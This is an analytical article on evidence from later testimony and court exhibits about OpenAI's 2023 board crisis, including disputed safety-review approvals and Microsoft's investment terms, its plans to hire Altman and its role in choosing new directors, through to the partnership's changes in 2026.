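Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence in any of the three disputes, because she was under oath and had heard Altman's statement herself. It also weakens one of Musk's arguments. His lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and Schizer said no board could accept that. But if Murati is right, the review took place.

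### Trust, safety and the release protocol

Mowshowitz has long maintained that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety". In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, his commentary on Sutskever's deposition, he attributes it to ordinary business problems, above all lying and bad management. He thinks Altman's side deflected attention from these by blaming effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. The origin of the evidence supports him, since two senior executives supplied most of it, and much of it was about jobs and rivalries.

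OpenAI's lawyer tried to suggest another motive by asking Sutskever about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic. Sutskever testified that over the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive director. Toner has disputed his account. Sutskever said the talks were extremely brief, and they began after the firing, so they are weak evidence of why the directors acted.

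The directors' distrust of Altman was partly about safety. All three disputes over approvals were about whether people at OpenAI could rely on Altman for accurate and complete information about safety checks. That could alarm directors who did not think GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous but expected more powerful models later. McCauley testified that the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Farrow and Marantz quote Sutskever as concluding that Altman's conduct did not create "an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". WilmerHale was probably right that no fear about a particular product prompted the firing, but the directors also distrusted the information they needed to judge whether products were safe.

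The disputes also partly undercut the article's description of the release protocol as "honed", because the protocol depended on people insisting that it be followed. The joint safety board did not simply approve the GPT-4 enhancements, and Murati got GPT-4 Turbo reviewed. But Microsoft, which had helped to set up the process, bypassed it in India, and OpenAI's directors twice learned of problems by chance or by asking for the paperwork themselves.

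The table sets the article's main claims about the board against this later evidence.

| Claim in the article | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Altman misrepresented directors' views while trying to remove Toner | Confirmed by Toner, and by McCauley under oath. Altman conceded clumsiness but denied manipulation. |
| The four directors no longer trusted him | Confirmed by Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and WilmerHale. |
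| The attempt to remove Toner led to the firing | Added to by Toner, who said the directors were already discussing it, and by Sutskever, who had considered it for at least a year. |
| The directors kept their plan secret because they feared Altman's response | Confirmed by Sutskever. |
| Some directors were inexperienced, in Altman's view | Supported by Sutskever, who blamed inexperience for the rushed process. |
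| The board upset a careful plan for releasing AI safely | Disputed by Hagey's and the New Yorker's accounts of the India test. Murati's testimony shows that the process could work, but also that Altman misinformed her about it. |

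## Microsoft's part, in its own emails, messages and testimony

Duhigg's article also covered how Microsoft and OpenAI came to work together, and the best evidence of this is Microsoft's own correspondence. GeekWire found much of it among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Musk's side selected these documents to support its case, so emails that show Microsoft holding back may be missing. Some names and figures are redacted in the public copies.

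### Doubts before the first billion

Microsoft had no part in OpenAI's founding. Hours after OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft, since Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer the following year with a deal for $50 million of computing over three years. An internal presentation promoted the deal partly as good publicity for Azure.

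In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, wrote that he would not "take a complete bath" on the deal, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

By January 2018 Scott had complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", a supplier of interchangeable chips. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Scott's main worry about turning OpenAI down was that the company might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure.

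In March 2018 Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote to Nadella and others. He added that he could not imagine they had paid for an open research effort so that it could become a closed, profit-making one. Microsoft invested in OpenAI 16 months later. Musk's lawsuit rested on much the same objection as Scott's.

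Google's progress helped to change Scott's mind. In June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the two companies' ability to train models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to develop its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives. When Scott defended the partnership to Stratechery in 2023, he talked about scarce talent and computing power, an explanation that is compatible with fear of a competitor but more flattering to give in public.

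Hood wrote that OpenAI's profit cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling OpenAI computing power.

### What the money bought

The 2019 investment let Microsoft block some of OpenAI's most important decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from that June describes Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions required the consent of limited partners (investors) who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none of them could go ahead without its consent.

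GeekWire's examples include a merger but not firing the chief executive. If the 2019 terms still applied, Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed that weekend.

Microsoft also had influence because OpenAI needed its next investment. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify investing up to $10 billion more. In January 2023 Nadella asked when ChatGPT would have a paid version and said that "sooner is best". These exchanges show that the companies were developing their release protocol under commercial pressure from Microsoft, though they do not prove that anyone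 cut short a safety check.

Nadella was uneasy about the relationship too. In an April 2022 email that GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook it. Nadella testified that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

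In January 2023 Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, told the company's board to expect a return of up to $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times the money. That figure would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Nadella responded in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

David Schizer, the nonprofit expert who testified for Musk, compared this with the nonprofit's share. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the targets for all the parties came to $275 billion, of which the nonprofit would get $6.08 billion, or about 2%. The nonprofit would also keep any profit left after everyone had reached their targets, so the 2% understates what it stood to gain. But Schizer pointed out that the annual increases would come out of that remaining profit.

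### The weekend of the firing

That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck" when she called minutes before the firing. He added that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

Early on Saturday 18 November, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening, Nadella sent him a message from Smith. The message said Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence", and would file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk".

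Microsoft was evidently preparing to hire Altman while it was still trying persuasion and pressure. The subsidiary was ready about 32 hours after the firing, a day before Sunday's talks at OpenAI's offices broke down. This complicates Duhigg's account of a three-part plan in which Microsoft would hire Altman only if the other two approaches failed.

Hiring Altman's team may still have been a last resort. Nadella said in his deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. Microsoft estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to match the staff's pay and the OpenAI shares they had not yet fully earned. Vocolife's *Nadella Denies Demanding Altman Reinstatement at OpenAI*, a summary of a Law360 court report, gives up to $29 billion, which may be a maximum rather than the estimate. Even $25 billion is nearly twice what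 Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, which was a strong reason to prefer that Altman got his old job back.

Toner, one of the directors, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In her view, Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage" to demand his return.

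### Vetting the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, while his return was still uncertain, Altman texted Nadella and Scott to ask who should sit on the new board. Nadella soon brought in Smith. The court first released the conversation with most of the names blacked out, but GeekWire reported that a version shown at the trial disclosed many of them.

One candidate was Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott's reaction was "strong strong no", and Nadella opposed her too. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist whom Scott had suggested, because Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that Greene and Gordon both had ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI.

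The executives also suggested candidates. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith recommended the media executive Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief of Netflix. Scott called Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, "great" and listed six more people. He also joked that he could leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, to which Nadella gave a thumbs down.

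GeekWire described all this as close to a "shadow veto". That fits Greene and Gordon, neither of whom joined the board, but not Summers. Smith called him "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers got the seat. Of the people Microsoft's executives are known to have suggested, only Desmond-Hellmann became a director, four months later. So Microsoft could probably keep out someone from a competitor, but it could not simply pick the board. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors.

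Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had proposed nobody with a background in AI safety. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem, and OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up". That was reasonable when OpenAI's staff were about to walk out. It also meant that Microsoft was helping to replace Toner and McCauley without looking for anyone who shared their concern about safety checks.

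### Nadella on the witness stand

Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that he had been "pretty surprised" by the firing and thought a director should have contacted OpenAI's largest investor beforehand. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies". He described the handling of the firing as "amateur city, as far as I was concerned".

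Nadella's complaint about the lack of an explanation is easy to believe, since the directors were just as reluctant to explain themselves to OpenAI's own executives. His theory about jealousy is much weaker, because the directors had Sutskever's memo. The theory mostly reflects how little they had told Nadella.

Nadella also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. McCauley had said in her deposition that he seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, according to People Matters, a business publication. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella said he needed to be the adult in the room and get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return. Kahn writes that Nadella worked with Altman to press the board to reverse its decision.

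The denial may well be literally true. None of the messages reported from the exhibits contains an ultimatum, but most were between Nadella, his colleagues and Altman, so they would not show what Nadella said to the directors. Some important conversations also took place by phone. "Call when done," Nadella wrote on the Saturday morning, before he explained his idea. The messages do establish that Microsoft was helping Altman prepare to leave and, three days later, helping him negotiate his return. Nadella hardly needed to demand anything once the directors knew that Altman and most of the staff had somewhere else to go.

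Nadella was also testifying for a defendant. Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, so the company stood to benefit if Nadella described its influence as advice the board could ignore. Musk's lawyer confronted Nadella with his remark to Kara Swisher about OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella said he had meant the technology, which Microsoft could have kept using if OpenAI had collapsed. That is plausible, because he was trying to reassure investors and customers during the crisis. The verdict did not settle how much influence Microsoft had.

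### The partnership since the crisis

Microsoft pushed for its observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis, then gave it up in July 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft cited "significant progress" and said it no longer needed the seat. By then it was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI. Kahn reports that the firing left Nadella shaken, and that in March 2024 Microsoft spent $650 million to hire the technical staff of the startup Inflection and license its technology. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of a new AI division. The division made slow progress at first, partly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited the size of the models it could train.

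Microsoft's approval rights became most valuable in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to do so, and an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the change. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would have a 32.5% stake, which fell to 27% after the new investors came in. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts.

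Before the deal, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. An independent panel must now make that judgement, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

The companies loosened their ties again in 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft had displaced Amazon as OpenAI's supplier in 2016. By the end of July, Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment for roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

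Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI on 31 March 2026 and had paid in $11.8 billion of its $13 billion commitment, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Later investments may have diluted that stake. OpenAI is also a major customer, and Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of the company's total. Corden (2026) reported in August on an analysis that attributed around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

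Copilot has grown quickly from a small base. Businesses were paying for 15 million Microsoft 365 Copilot subscriptions in January 2026, when Microsoft disclosed the number for the first time (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). That was about 3% of its office suite's commercial subscribers. Microsoft (2026) told investors that the number was over 30 million by July and that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users. The office suite had 470 million paid seats in October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*), so roughly 6% of them now come with Copilot. Microsoft gave no new subscription total that month, but daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

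Copilot now uses Anthropic's models and Microsoft's own as well as OpenAI's, and 90% of its queries go through a setting that chooses a model automatically. Nadella told investors in July that this made the business more resilient, "because every model is substitutable".
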